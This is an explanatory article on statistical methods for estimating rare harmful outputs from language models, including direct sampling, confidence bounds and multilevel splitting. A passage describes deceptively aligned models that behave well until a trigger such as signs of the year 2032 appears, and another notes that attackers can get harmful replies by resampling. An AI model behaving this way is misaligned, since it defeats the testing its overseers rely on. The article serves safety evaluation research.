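# Estimating the probability of rare outputs from a language model given a fixed prompt

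## Random prompts and random answers: two different probabilities

A large language model produces a reply to a prompt piece by piece. In ordinary use it picks each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different reply every time. Nearly all of those replies may be fine, but a few may be failures, such as working instructions for a crime or an invented medical fact. If the chance of a failure is one in a million, someone who tries the prompt a hundred times will almost certainly see none. Rare-output estimation is the attempt to estimate that chance even when no failure has been seen.

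Researchers have been estimating two different probabilities. In one, the prompt is fixed and the reply is random, while in the other, the input is random and fully determines the system's reply. They are easy to confuse because both are described as very small probabilities of "failure".

### A distribution over replies

A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is finite, on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. At each step the network computes one score per token, its logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Write $c$ for the prompt, $x_{<t}$ for the part of the reply that already exists, and $z_v$ for the score of token $v$. Then

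$$p(v \mid c, x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws a special symbol that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply, or completion, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

So for a fixed prompt the model under study, the target model, is simply a probability distribution over completions. (Aboulalaâ adds a technical condition: the probabilities of finite completions sum to one only if generation is certain to stop. A length limit takes care of that in practice.)

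There are too many possible completions to list them all and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of just 20 tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). As a result, almost every individual completion is extremely improbable. If each token in a 200-token reply has probability 0.6, the whole reply has a probability below $10^{-44}$, even if it is unremarkable. A "rare output" therefore means a class of completions whose total probability is small.

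Operators can reshape the distribution before they sample from it. The commonest adjustment is temperature, written $\tau$, which divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it, which can change the probability of a rare token by orders of magnitude. For example, if a token has probability 1 in 10,000 and a single competitor, its probability drops to about 1 in 100 million at $\tau = 0.5$ and rises to about 1 in 100 at $\tau = 2$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the prompt determines the reply.

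Truncated sampling excludes improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold $p$. The set therefore grows when the model's probabilities are spread out and shrinks when they are concentrated. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) because they found the tail of the distribution unreliable.

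Truncation eliminates a rare failure that depends on one very improbable token, but a completion can also be rare because it requires a series of fairly likely tokens. For example, eight tokens in a row with probability 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 1 in 15,000, and top-p sampling at a threshold of 0.95 would keep every one of them. Either way, a failure probability is defined for a model together with its decoding settings. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for computing bounds on such probabilities, also treats the settings as part of the definition of the distribution under test.

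Greedy decoding is deterministic in theory but slightly less so on real hardware. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws) for each prompt. Even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, the model classifying the replies gave different verdicts across seeds for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model tested. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding in the processors' arithmetic and partly to noise in the classifying model. The discussion below idealises greedy decoding as deterministic.

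### Three failure probabilities

The probability of a completion indicates how typical it is, but deciding whether it is acceptable requires a judge, which is a rule or classifier $h(x,c)$ that returns 1 if completion $x$ is a failure in reply to prompt $c$, and 0 if not. The judge can be as simple as a search for a forbidden word. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model trained to grade harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts a grade of 0.75 or more as harmful. A different cut-off would define a different event with a different probability.

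With a judge in hand, the per-prompt failure probability is

$$\pi(c) = \Pr_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\big[h(x,c) = 1\big] = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, h(x,c)$$

The prompt is a constant here. All the chance lies in the draw of the completion. Angell and colleagues call this quantity "query-risk".

An image classifier is the plainest case of the other problem. Take one photograph, add random noise to its pixels, and ask how often the classifier gives the wrong label. The classifier itself involves no chance, since the same pixels always produce the same label; only the noise varies. More generally, let $f$ be a deterministic predictor and $D$ a stated distribution of inputs. The input failure probability is

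$$\Pr_{c \sim D}\big[h(f(c),c) = 1\big]$$

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied to language models the question that Webb and colleagues had studied in computer vision in 2019. They give random strings of tokens to a small language model with greedy decoding, and a "failure" occurs when the model ranks one chosen token as the most likely next token. In Wu and Hilton's formulas $x$ stands for the input, whereas in those of Angell and colleagues it stands for the output.

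In use, both things vary. People send different prompts and the model samples its replies. The joint failure rate averages the per-prompt failure probability over the prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[\pi(c)\big] = \sum_c D(c) \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, h(x,c)$$

The joint failure rate includes the other two probabilities as special cases. If $D$ puts all its weight on a single prompt, the rate is $\pi(c)$ for that prompt. With greedy decoding, every $\pi(c)$ is either 0 or 1, so the rate is the share of prompts on which the greedy reply fails, which is the input failure probability.

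The two probabilities can be treated mathematically as the same kind of quantity, but the location of the randomness matters for what anyone can do about the failures. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) says that he normally thinks of the model as deterministic, but that this hardly matters because one can treat any randomness in the model as extra random bits in the input. Hydari and Iqbal explain why this is literally true on a computer, which samples with a pseudo-random number generator. Once the generator's state, the prompt, the settings and the numerical environment are all fixed, so is the reply. $\pi(c)$ is therefore an input failure probability in which the random input is the seed. A developer can block a bad prompt or train the model to handle it, but can't do this for a bad seed, because a seed is bad only in combination with one prompt and one set of decoding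 settings. An invented pair of models illustrates the difference.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose model A always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never fails on the rest, while model B fails on 1 reply in 10,000 whatever the prompt. (Model A is a simplification, since softmax gives every token some probability and a real model would hardly ever have $\pi(c)$ at exactly 0 or 1 without truncation.) Both models have the same joint failure rate, $0.0001 \times 1$ for A and $1 \times 0.0001$ for B, so a company that logged a year of traffic would count about the same number of failures from either.

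Greedy decoding gives very different test results for A and B. A still fails on each of its bad prompts, because every reply to them is a failure. B's greedy replies may well all be sound. A greedy reply with a probability above 1 in 10,000 cannot be a failure, because B's failing replies to any given prompt have a total probability of only 1 in 10,000. This guarantee may not apply to long replies, since even the greedy reply can be far less probable than that. If B's greedy replies are all sound, its input failure probability under greedy decoding is zero, and no number of greedy tests will reveal the problem, even though it affects every prompt.

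Even when a tester samples the replies, the chance of seeing at least one failure depends on how the tester divides them between new prompts and repeats. The chances below are for a total of 10,000 replies.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random prompts, one greedy reply each | 63% | 0% |
| 10,000 random prompts, one sampled reply each | 63% | 63% |
| 100 random prompts, 100 sampled replies each | 1% | 63% |
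| 1 random prompt, 10,000 sampled replies | 0.01% | 63% |

The 63% is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, which is close to $1 - 1/e$. For B, this probability is the same however the tester divides the replies among prompts, because every reply carries the same risk. For A, only the number of different prompts matters. A tester who repeats one prompt 10,000 times will see A fail only if that prompt is a bad one, and then every reply will be a failure.

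The row with one sampled reply per prompt resembles a common way of running a safety test. Such a test can't distinguish the two models, because each reply fails independently with probability 1 in 10,000 in both, so the number of failures has the same distribution. To tell them apart, the tester has to sample another reply to a prompt that failed. A is certain to fail again, while B almost certainly won't.

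Users would also notice the difference. Someone who gets a bad reply from B can usually get a good one by trying again. Trying again doesn't help with A, and anyone who finds a bad prompt can share it as a reliable exploit. An attacker can get a bad reply from B without finding a special prompt, by asking about 10,000 times.

The two models' failure rates also change for different reasons. If a new group of users sends A's bad prompts 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, A's joint failure rate rises a hundredfold, to 1%, while B's stays the same. B's rate is sensitive to the operator's settings instead. If its failures depend on one improbable token with a single competitor, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would raise its rate to roughly 1% too.

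In real models, whether a reply is harmful seems to depend on both the prompt and the random sampling. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without jailbreaks, and compared one greedy reply per request with 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful greedy reply, while 74.0% drew at least one harmful sampled reply. Qwen2.5-7B had the same greedy rate, so a tester using only greedy replies would have rated the two models as equally safe, but its sampled rate was 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

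The high percentages need careful reading because a request counts if even one of its 10,000 replies fails, and these were requests for harmful help, not ordinary traffic. They do show that many prompts with a sound greedy reply have a $\pi(c)$ of around 1 in 10,000 or higher. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn had already found a similar gap in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024). They sampled 1,024 replies to a single query, and for every model they tried, the average toxicity of the samples exceeded that of the greedy reply.

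In Larsen's results, between 18% and 28% of the harmful prompts changed verdict (refusal, partial answer or compliance) at least once across 20 combinations of seed and temperature. Twenty replies are far too few to detect a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, so some of the prompts whose verdict never changed may still have one. But the experiment does show that $\pi(c)$ varies a great deal from prompt to prompt, so these models are less uniform than Model B.

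### Two kinds of repair

The obvious repair for Model A is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce the bad output and use them as additional training data. Wu and Hilton describe it as the most common remedy, but point out that training against inputs from one search method generally gives weak protection against another method. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes further limitations. Users may accidentally enter bad inputs that the developers' own attackers, the red team, never considered, and some users will search for them with more resources than the red team had. Random search also works only when bad prompts are common enough to find. A red team will find some if they make up 1 in 10,000 prompts, but probably not if they make up 1 in a trillion.

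None of this helps much with Model B. A red team that samples enough will get failures from B on any prompt, and it would be a mistake to treat those prompts as the cause, since neighbouring prompts are just as likely to produce failures. The developer has to lower the probability of failing replies on all prompts at once.

Greedy decoding would prevent B's failures if B's greedy replies are sound, but *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* reported that decoding methods that maximise probability produced bland, repetitive text, at least with the models of 2019. Training can also make a model more deterministic. *Leak@k* (2025), a study of attempts to make models forget particular information, discusses a training objective that reduces leaks in this way. It argues that the objective also reduces diversity, and that a proper remedy would preserve diversity while ensuring that the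 model never samples the sensitive tokens. A filter that checks each reply before the user sees it would work for both A and B, to the extent that it recognises the failure.

### Who wants which number

Wu and Hilton wrote *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation concerned with worst-case behaviour in AI systems, and they are interested in something like Model A. The paper gives three circumstances in which a very rare bad input would matter. The model may receive many more inputs in use than in training, so that an event too rare to show up in training happens later, and some events are unacceptable even once. The inputs may shift, by accident or because an attacker chooses them. Or the model may be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well only while it detects signs of being in training.

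Hilton illustrates deceptive alignment with a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032 and behaves normally until it finds them. Testers could forge newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect the inconsistencies. He suggests randomising the details that the testers cannot get right, such as the name of the president, so that the resulting distribution includes an input the model would classify as coming from 2032. The testers then need a method that registers the probability of that input, however small, without having to find it.

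In this case, the size of the estimate does not predict how often users will see the behavior, because nobody expects real prompts to look like a deliberately broad distribution of half-forged newspapers. The Alignment Research Center also argues that estimates need not be very accurate to distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one, because the deceptive model would behave catastrophically much more often.

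Angell and colleagues are closer to wanting a forecast. They note that people send language models billions of queries a day, while safety tests have mostly varied the inputs and sampled only one or a few replies to each. In their example, a service receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of failure, so it produces at least one harmful reply a day on average. At that scale, the difference between a $\pi(c)$ of $10^{-4}$ and one of $10^{-7}$ matters in practice, and it can't be measured from a single reply per prompt.

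Each question can reveal failures that the other misses. Perfect estimates of $\pi(c)$ for every prompt in a test set would still miss a 2032 trigger if none of the prompts contained it, and Model B could pass a perfect greedy analysis of all possible prompts. Wu and Hilton list their restriction to a single greedily chosen token as a limitation, since the behaviour people worry about usually spans long stretches of generated text. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates for individual prompts with methods like Wu and Hilton's for distributions of prompts.

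## Counting failures in repeated samples

The simplest way to estimate $\pi(c)$ is to send the same prompt many times, judge every reply and count the failures. This is direct sampling, also called naive or brute-force Monte Carlo. It requires no assumptions about how the model works, and elementary statistics is enough to calculate its error. Its drawback is that it needs many samples when failures are rare, because the number required is inversely proportional to $\pi(c)$.

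### The price of a precise count

Suppose a tester draws $n$ completions independently, with the same decoding settings each time, and the judge marks $k$ of them as failures. Since the prompt is fixed, write $\pi$ for $\pi(c)$. The count then has a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\pi^k (1-\pi)^{n-k}$$

The natural estimate is $\hat\pi = k/n$. It is unbiased, meaning that it equals $\pi$ on average over repetitions of the whole test, and its standard error is $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)/n}$. Dividing by $\pi$ gives the relative error:

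$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{n\pi}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\pi}}$$

The expected number of failures in the sample is $n\pi$, and when failures are rare, the relative error of the estimate depends almost entirely on this number. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, which means about 100 million completions if $\pi$ is one in a million. At the same $\pi$, a relative error of 1% requires 10 billion completions, as *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) also calculates. At 200 tokens per completion, even the smaller sample comes to 20 billion tokens for a single prompt, all of which the judge has to read.

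*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends setting the margin of error in proportion to the probability being estimated, because an absolute margin can be far larger than a rare failure's probability. A margin of one percentage point is fine for a failure rate of 30% but useless for a rate of one in a million, even though an absolute margin would seem to require far fewer samples.

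An unbiased estimator can still be far off when the sample is too small. If $\pi$ is one in a million and the tester samples 10,000 completions, there is a 99% chance of seeing no failures and estimating zero. In nearly all the remaining cases there is one failure, and the estimate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. The estimates average to $\pi$, but each one has a large error relative to $\pi$. For this reason, *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts an estimate of zero as a substantial error, however close it is to $\pi$ in absolute terms.

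Direct sampling has the advantage that its accuracy does not depend on the number of dimensions or on the shape of the set of failures, which could even be fractal (Beck and Zuev, *Rare Event Simulation*, 2015). For a language model, this means that the error for a given number of samples depends only on the total probability of the failing completions, however they are distributed among the possible ones. Methods that need fewer samples lose some of this advantage because they rely on knowing something about where the failures are. But they can save many samples. According to *Safe Start* (2026), a good method can make the required number of samples grow only logarithmically as the probability falls.

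### When no failure appears

A clean run of $n$ completions is still informative, because a high failure probability would have made it unlikely. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $\pi$ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$\pi_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of $n$ independent completions fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. This approximation is known as the rule of three, and the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. For example, no failures in 10,000 completions gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

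Ruling out a failure probability is much cheaper than measuring it:

| Failure probability | Completions for 10% relative error | Clean completions for a 95% upper bound at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 million | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 100 million | about 3 million |

The last column assumes that the run produces no failures, which has only a 5% chance of happening if $\pi$ is exactly at the bound. A tester who wants to show with 3 million completions that $\pi$ is below one in a million is therefore likely to succeed only if $\pi$ is well below that. If $\pi$ is one in 10 million, the run produces no failures 74% of the time.

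Drug-safety researchers use the same rule when a side effect does not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that the drug may still cause the side effect, and warns that the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the real one. The bound depends only on the sample size, so comparing bounds can mislead. A model with no failures in 1,000 completions gets an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, while a model with 10 failures in 10,000 gets one below 2 in 1,000. The first model may well be safer but has a higher bound because it was tested less.

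The 95% describes the procedure. Over many tests, the bound will be below the true value at most 5% of the time. Saying how probable different values of $\pi$ are requires a prior, a distribution of belief before the test. Beck and Zuev use a uniform prior, under which belief after $k$ failures in $n$ samples follows a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. After 10,000 samples with no failures, this also puts 95% of the probability below about 3 in 10,000. But the uniform prior gave that region only 0.03% of the probability, which seems far too pessimistic for a harmless prompt and a safety-trained model. A tester with good reason to expect a low rate would get a lower figure, but it would depend partly on that expectation.

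### Intervals around a small count

Once some failures have appeared, the tester needs an interval around $k/n$. The textbook choice, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. It is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures it has zero width, as if the test had proved that $\pi$ is zero, and with one to three failures its lower end is negative. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that the interval's erratic behaviour is more persistent than people had appreciated, and that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe to use are unreliable.

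The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of $\pi$ instead of from the estimate. It contains every $\pi$ that satisfies

$$|\hat\pi - \pi| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}}$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the $\pi$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower end is the $\pi$ at which the probability of $k$ or more failures is 2.5%. For 10,000 completions, the three 95% intervals are as follows, in failures per 10,000.

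| Interval | No failures | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.8 | 5.4 to 18.4 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 3.7 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

(The Clopper–Pearson limit for no failures is above the 3.0 of the rule of three because a two-sided interval reserves half of its 5% for the other side.)

If 10 of 10,000 completions are failures, the estimated failure probability is 1 in 1,000, and the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.84 \times 10^{-3}$, nearly a fourfold range. Angell and colleagues give this interval in a footnote but misprint the upper end as $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, which is below the estimate.

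The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals hardly differ in this case, and the choice between them depends on how serious a mistake would be. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains $\pi$ at least 95% of the time, whatever its value, and usually more often, so it is wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below that for particular values of $\pi$. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends Clopper–Pearson where it is essential to be conservative, and Wilson for most practical purposes.

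A safety claim is normally a one-sided upper bound, and the Wilson bound's shortfall in coverage can matter here. If 10,000 samples contain no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 2.7 in 10,000, compared with 3.0 for Clopper–Pearson. When $\pi$ is just above 2.7 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 samples has no failures 6.7% of the time, so the Wilson bound is too low more often than the 5% allowed. Clopper–Pearson therefore seems the better choice for claiming that a model is safe enough.

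All these formulas assume that the tester fixed $n$ in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the first failure and then reports one over the number of samples will overestimate $\pi$ on average, by a factor of about 9 if the true value is 1 in 10,000. If the tester stops after $r$ failures, with $r$ at least 2, and has drawn $N$ samples in total, then $(r-1)/(N-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of $\pi$.

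### Ten thousand replies to each harmful request

Angell and colleagues applied direct sampling on a large scale, collecting over 15 million completions from the five models for 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. That total is still less than a sixth of the samples needed to estimate a one-in-a-million probability with 10% relative error for a single prompt. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful reply from each model.

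| Model | Greedy reply harmful | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy column hardly separates the last four models, whose percentages correspond to 5, 5, 3 and 1 requests out of 313. If we treat the requests as a sample of harmful requests in general, the Wilson intervals for Llama-3.1-8B (0.7% to 3.7%) and Olmo-3-7B (0.1% to 1.8%) overlap. Under repeated sampling, these two models differ fourfold.

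The right-hand column is roughly a count of the requests whose $\pi$ exceeds 7 in 100,000, since a request at that level has an even chance of producing at least one failure in 10,000 replies. It gives no definite information about the rest. About 26% of the requests drew no harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B, and each of those has a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000. With 313 requests, as many as 16 such bounds could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, a tester can divide the 5% by 313, which raises the bound for a request with no harmful replies to 8.7 in 10,000.

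The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With fewer samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model has more requests with a moderate failure probability and the other has more with a low one. A request with failure probability $\pi$ has a $1-(1-\pi)^n$ chance of producing at least one failure in $n$ samples, so requests with a moderate probability tend to be counted early, and those with a low probability are gradually added as $n$ grows.

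An invented example shows why neither order settles which model is safer. Suppose model C fails 1% of the time on 20% of requests and never on the others. Model D fails 1% of the time on 5% of requests, 3 times in 10,000 on another 60%, and never on the rest. After 100 samples per request, the expected share with at least one failure is 13% for C and 5% for D. After 10,000 samples, it is 20% for C and 62% for D. Yet C's joint failure rate is about three times D's throughout. An attacker with the patience to ask 10,000 times would find D the easier target, while ordinary users would see more failures from C. A tester who has already collected the replies can report the average of $k/n$ as well as the number of requests that ever failed. (How best to divide samples between prompts is a separate problem.)

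### Guarantees from about a thousand samples

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn derive formal upper bounds from repeated sampling. Their main application is unlearning, or training a model to forget particular information. They draw independent replies to a fixed prompt and assume a perfect judge, which either gives a yes-or-no verdict or scores the extent of the leak from 0 to 1. The bounds hold whatever the shape of the model's output distribution. The experiments normally used 1,024 samples and a 99% confidence level.

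For yes-or-no verdicts they use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. If none of the 1,024 replies leaks, it comes to about 0.45%.

Graded scores call for something else, because a tester may not know in advance what degree of leakage matters. Scholten and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores can stray from the true one at any point. Let $F_n(s)$ be the fraction of sampled replies with a score of at most $s$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the following holds for every threshold $s$ at once:

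$$\Pr(\text{score} > s) \le 1 - F_n(s) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

They derive their other two bounds, on the mean and standard deviation of the score, from the same inequality. The mean of a score between 0 and 1 is one minus the area under its cumulative distribution, so a bound on that distribution also bounds the mean.

The bound for graded scores is poorly suited to rare failures. Its last term keeps it from going below 4.7 percentage points at $n = 1{,}024$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, even if every reply is clean. Reducing that term to 1 in 10,000 would take about 230 million samples, while the Clopper–Pearson bound reaches 1 in 10,000 with 46,000 clean samples. A tester worried about a rare, serious leak should therefore choose a threshold before looking at the data and treat each score as a yes-or-no verdict.

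The failures that greedy evaluation missed in these experiments were often not very rare. One test used a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted a leak when an answer contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the knowledge appeared to be gone. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak probability exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. At this sample size, a bound above 10% requires around 80 leaking answers, so the model leaked in about 8% or more of its sampled answers to each of those questions.

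The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles, and scored each answer by its overlap with the correct one. On one question, pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but quite different distributions of sampled scores. For two of the methods, the average over samples matched the greedy score across the dataset. But the scores varied considerably from sample to sample, and a single leaked password or identity number can do harm even when the average is good. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the three models tested generally looked robust under greedy decoding, but the Clopper–Pearson bounds showed that none of them was robust under sampling.

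Scholten and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, so their guarantees apply to that truncated distribution and may not hold if an operator raises top-p.

### Where counting is enough

Direct sampling is the sensible choice when failures are common enough to collect a fair number of them. At a failure probability of 1%, about 10,000 completions give 10% relative error, and an estimate within a factor of two takes far fewer. The tester can also apply a new judge or a stricter threshold to the stored replies without sampling again. Many of the faster methods aim their samples at one kind of failure, which makes those samples less reusable.

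Counting may also be the only option for a model available only through a company's interface, since it requires just the text of the replies. Angell and colleagues use a faster method, importance sampling from a copy of the model altered to fail more often, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Counting provides a check on faster methods. Angell and colleagues use their 10,000-sample counts as the reference for their importance-sampling estimates, and acknowledge that the counts are less reliable for low probabilities. A single failure in 10,000 samples, for example, has a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, a range of more than 200-fold. Some of their estimates are far too low to check by counting. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is $5 \times 10^{-12}$, so a tester would have to draw 200 billion completions to expect a single failure.

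Their comparison leaves out requests with no failures in the reference sample, which biases it. A request with a true $\pi$ of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 replies, and when it does, the count gives an estimate of at least 1 in 10,000. An accurate fast method's estimate would then appear too low by a factor of at least ten. A fairer check includes requests with no failures and compares totals. If a method assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to each of 100 requests, then 10,000 replies to each should produce about 10 failures in total. A total of 0 or 40 would be good evidence that the estimates are wrong, even though no single request has enough failures to test its own estimate.

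## Estimating failure over random inputs to a deterministic predictor

Direct sampling records only whether each input causes a failure. If a classifier labels a noisy image correctly, the failure count is the same whether the correct label scored far above the alternatives or barely above them. With a deterministic predictor, a tester can use this margin, because an input that nearly fails will do so every time, and similar inputs are a good place to look for failures. But finding failures by search doesn't show how probable they were. The methods below search in some way or extrapolate, while keeping track of the probability.

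### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate how often random noise makes a classifier mislabel an image. Their severity score is the margin by which the strongest wrong label beats the right one. Let $c$ be the noisy image, $z_i(c)$ the logit of label $i$, and $y$ the label that the classifier gives the clean image. Then

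$$s(c) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i(c) - z_y(c)$$

and the classifier fails when $s(c) \ge 0$. If a handwritten 3 gets a logit of 9 for "3" and 6.5 for its closest rival, "8", the score is −2.5.

Splitting places a series of rising thresholds, $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, between ordinary images and failures. An image that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so the probability of failure is a product of conditional probabilities (with $L_0 = -\infty$):

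$$\Pr[s(c) \ge 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big[s(c) \ge L_k \mid s(c) \ge L_{k-1}\big]$$

A failure probability of 3 in a million could consist of five factors of 0.1 and one of 0.3, each of which is easy to measure by counting. The algorithm chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ noisy images from the input distribution $D$ and compute their scores.
2. Set the next threshold at the score that the top tenth of the images reach, or at 0 if that score is already positive. Record the fraction of images that reach the threshold.
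3. Discard the other images, and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ images again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps that never take it below the threshold.
5. Return to step 2 until the threshold is 0, then multiply the recorded fractions.

Without step 4, the new set would consist of duplicates, which add no information. Step 4 uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution by a random walk. Each step of the walk adds a little noise to the current image $c$ to get a candidate $c'$. If the candidate's score is below the threshold, the walk stays at $c$. Otherwise it moves to $c'$ with probability $\min(1, D(c')/D(c))$. This formula assumes that proposing $c'$ from $c$ is as likely as the reverse. The rule leaves the distribution of images above the threshold unchanged, so the copies spread out over that region in proportion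 to $D$.

Engineers know the method as subset simulation and statisticians as adaptive multilevel splitting, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014).

The advantage of splitting over direct sampling grows as failures become rarer. Suppose the moved images were as good as independent ones. A factor of 0.1 estimated from $N$ images then has a squared relative error of $0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N$, and these squared errors roughly add over the factors. With Webb and colleagues' usual settings of 10,000 images and 1,000 steps per copy, estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 50 million classifier runs and gives a relative error of 7%. Direct sampling would take about 185 million runs for the same precision, so the saving is less than fourfold. At one in a billion, splitting takes about 80 million runs for a relative error of 9%, while direct sampling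 would take over 120 billion.

Splitting has three requirements, which an image classifier easily meets. The tester must be able to compute the input density, at least up to a constant, because the acceptance rule uses the ratio $D(c')/D(c)$. It must also be possible to make small changes to an input that usually change the score only a little, or nearly every candidate will fall below the threshold. Finally, the score must rise as inputs get closer to failure. A classifier with a hidden trigger could have ordinary margins on every image without the trigger, in which case raising the threshold would not move the samples toward failure.

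### How well it works on classifiers

In one test, Webb and colleagues used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. They checked 500 properties for which formal verification could prove whether any violating input exists. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that could be violated and estimated a probability of zero for the other 328. Direct sampling missed eight of the rarest violations, even with 10 billion samples per property. It also took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for a typical splitting run. The two methods agreed closely where violations were common enough to count by direct sampling.

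A result of zero from splitting doesn't prove that no failure exists. If there is none, the thresholds keep rising without ever reaching 0, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero when the running product falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment the minimum was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, and estimates near that level are too small to check by direct sampling.

Larger inputs require longer random walks for comparable accuracy. This was the case on CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have about four times as many input values as the handwritten digits of MNIST. The method also agreed with direct sampling on a network of about 2 million parameters, and took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate instead of an hour.

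The probability of failure can change even when the verdict of "robust" or "not robust" stays the same. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its resistance to changes of up to 0.2 also improved, but its resistance to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that the distance to the nearest bad input may matter more than how common bad inputs are if someone is deliberately looking for them.

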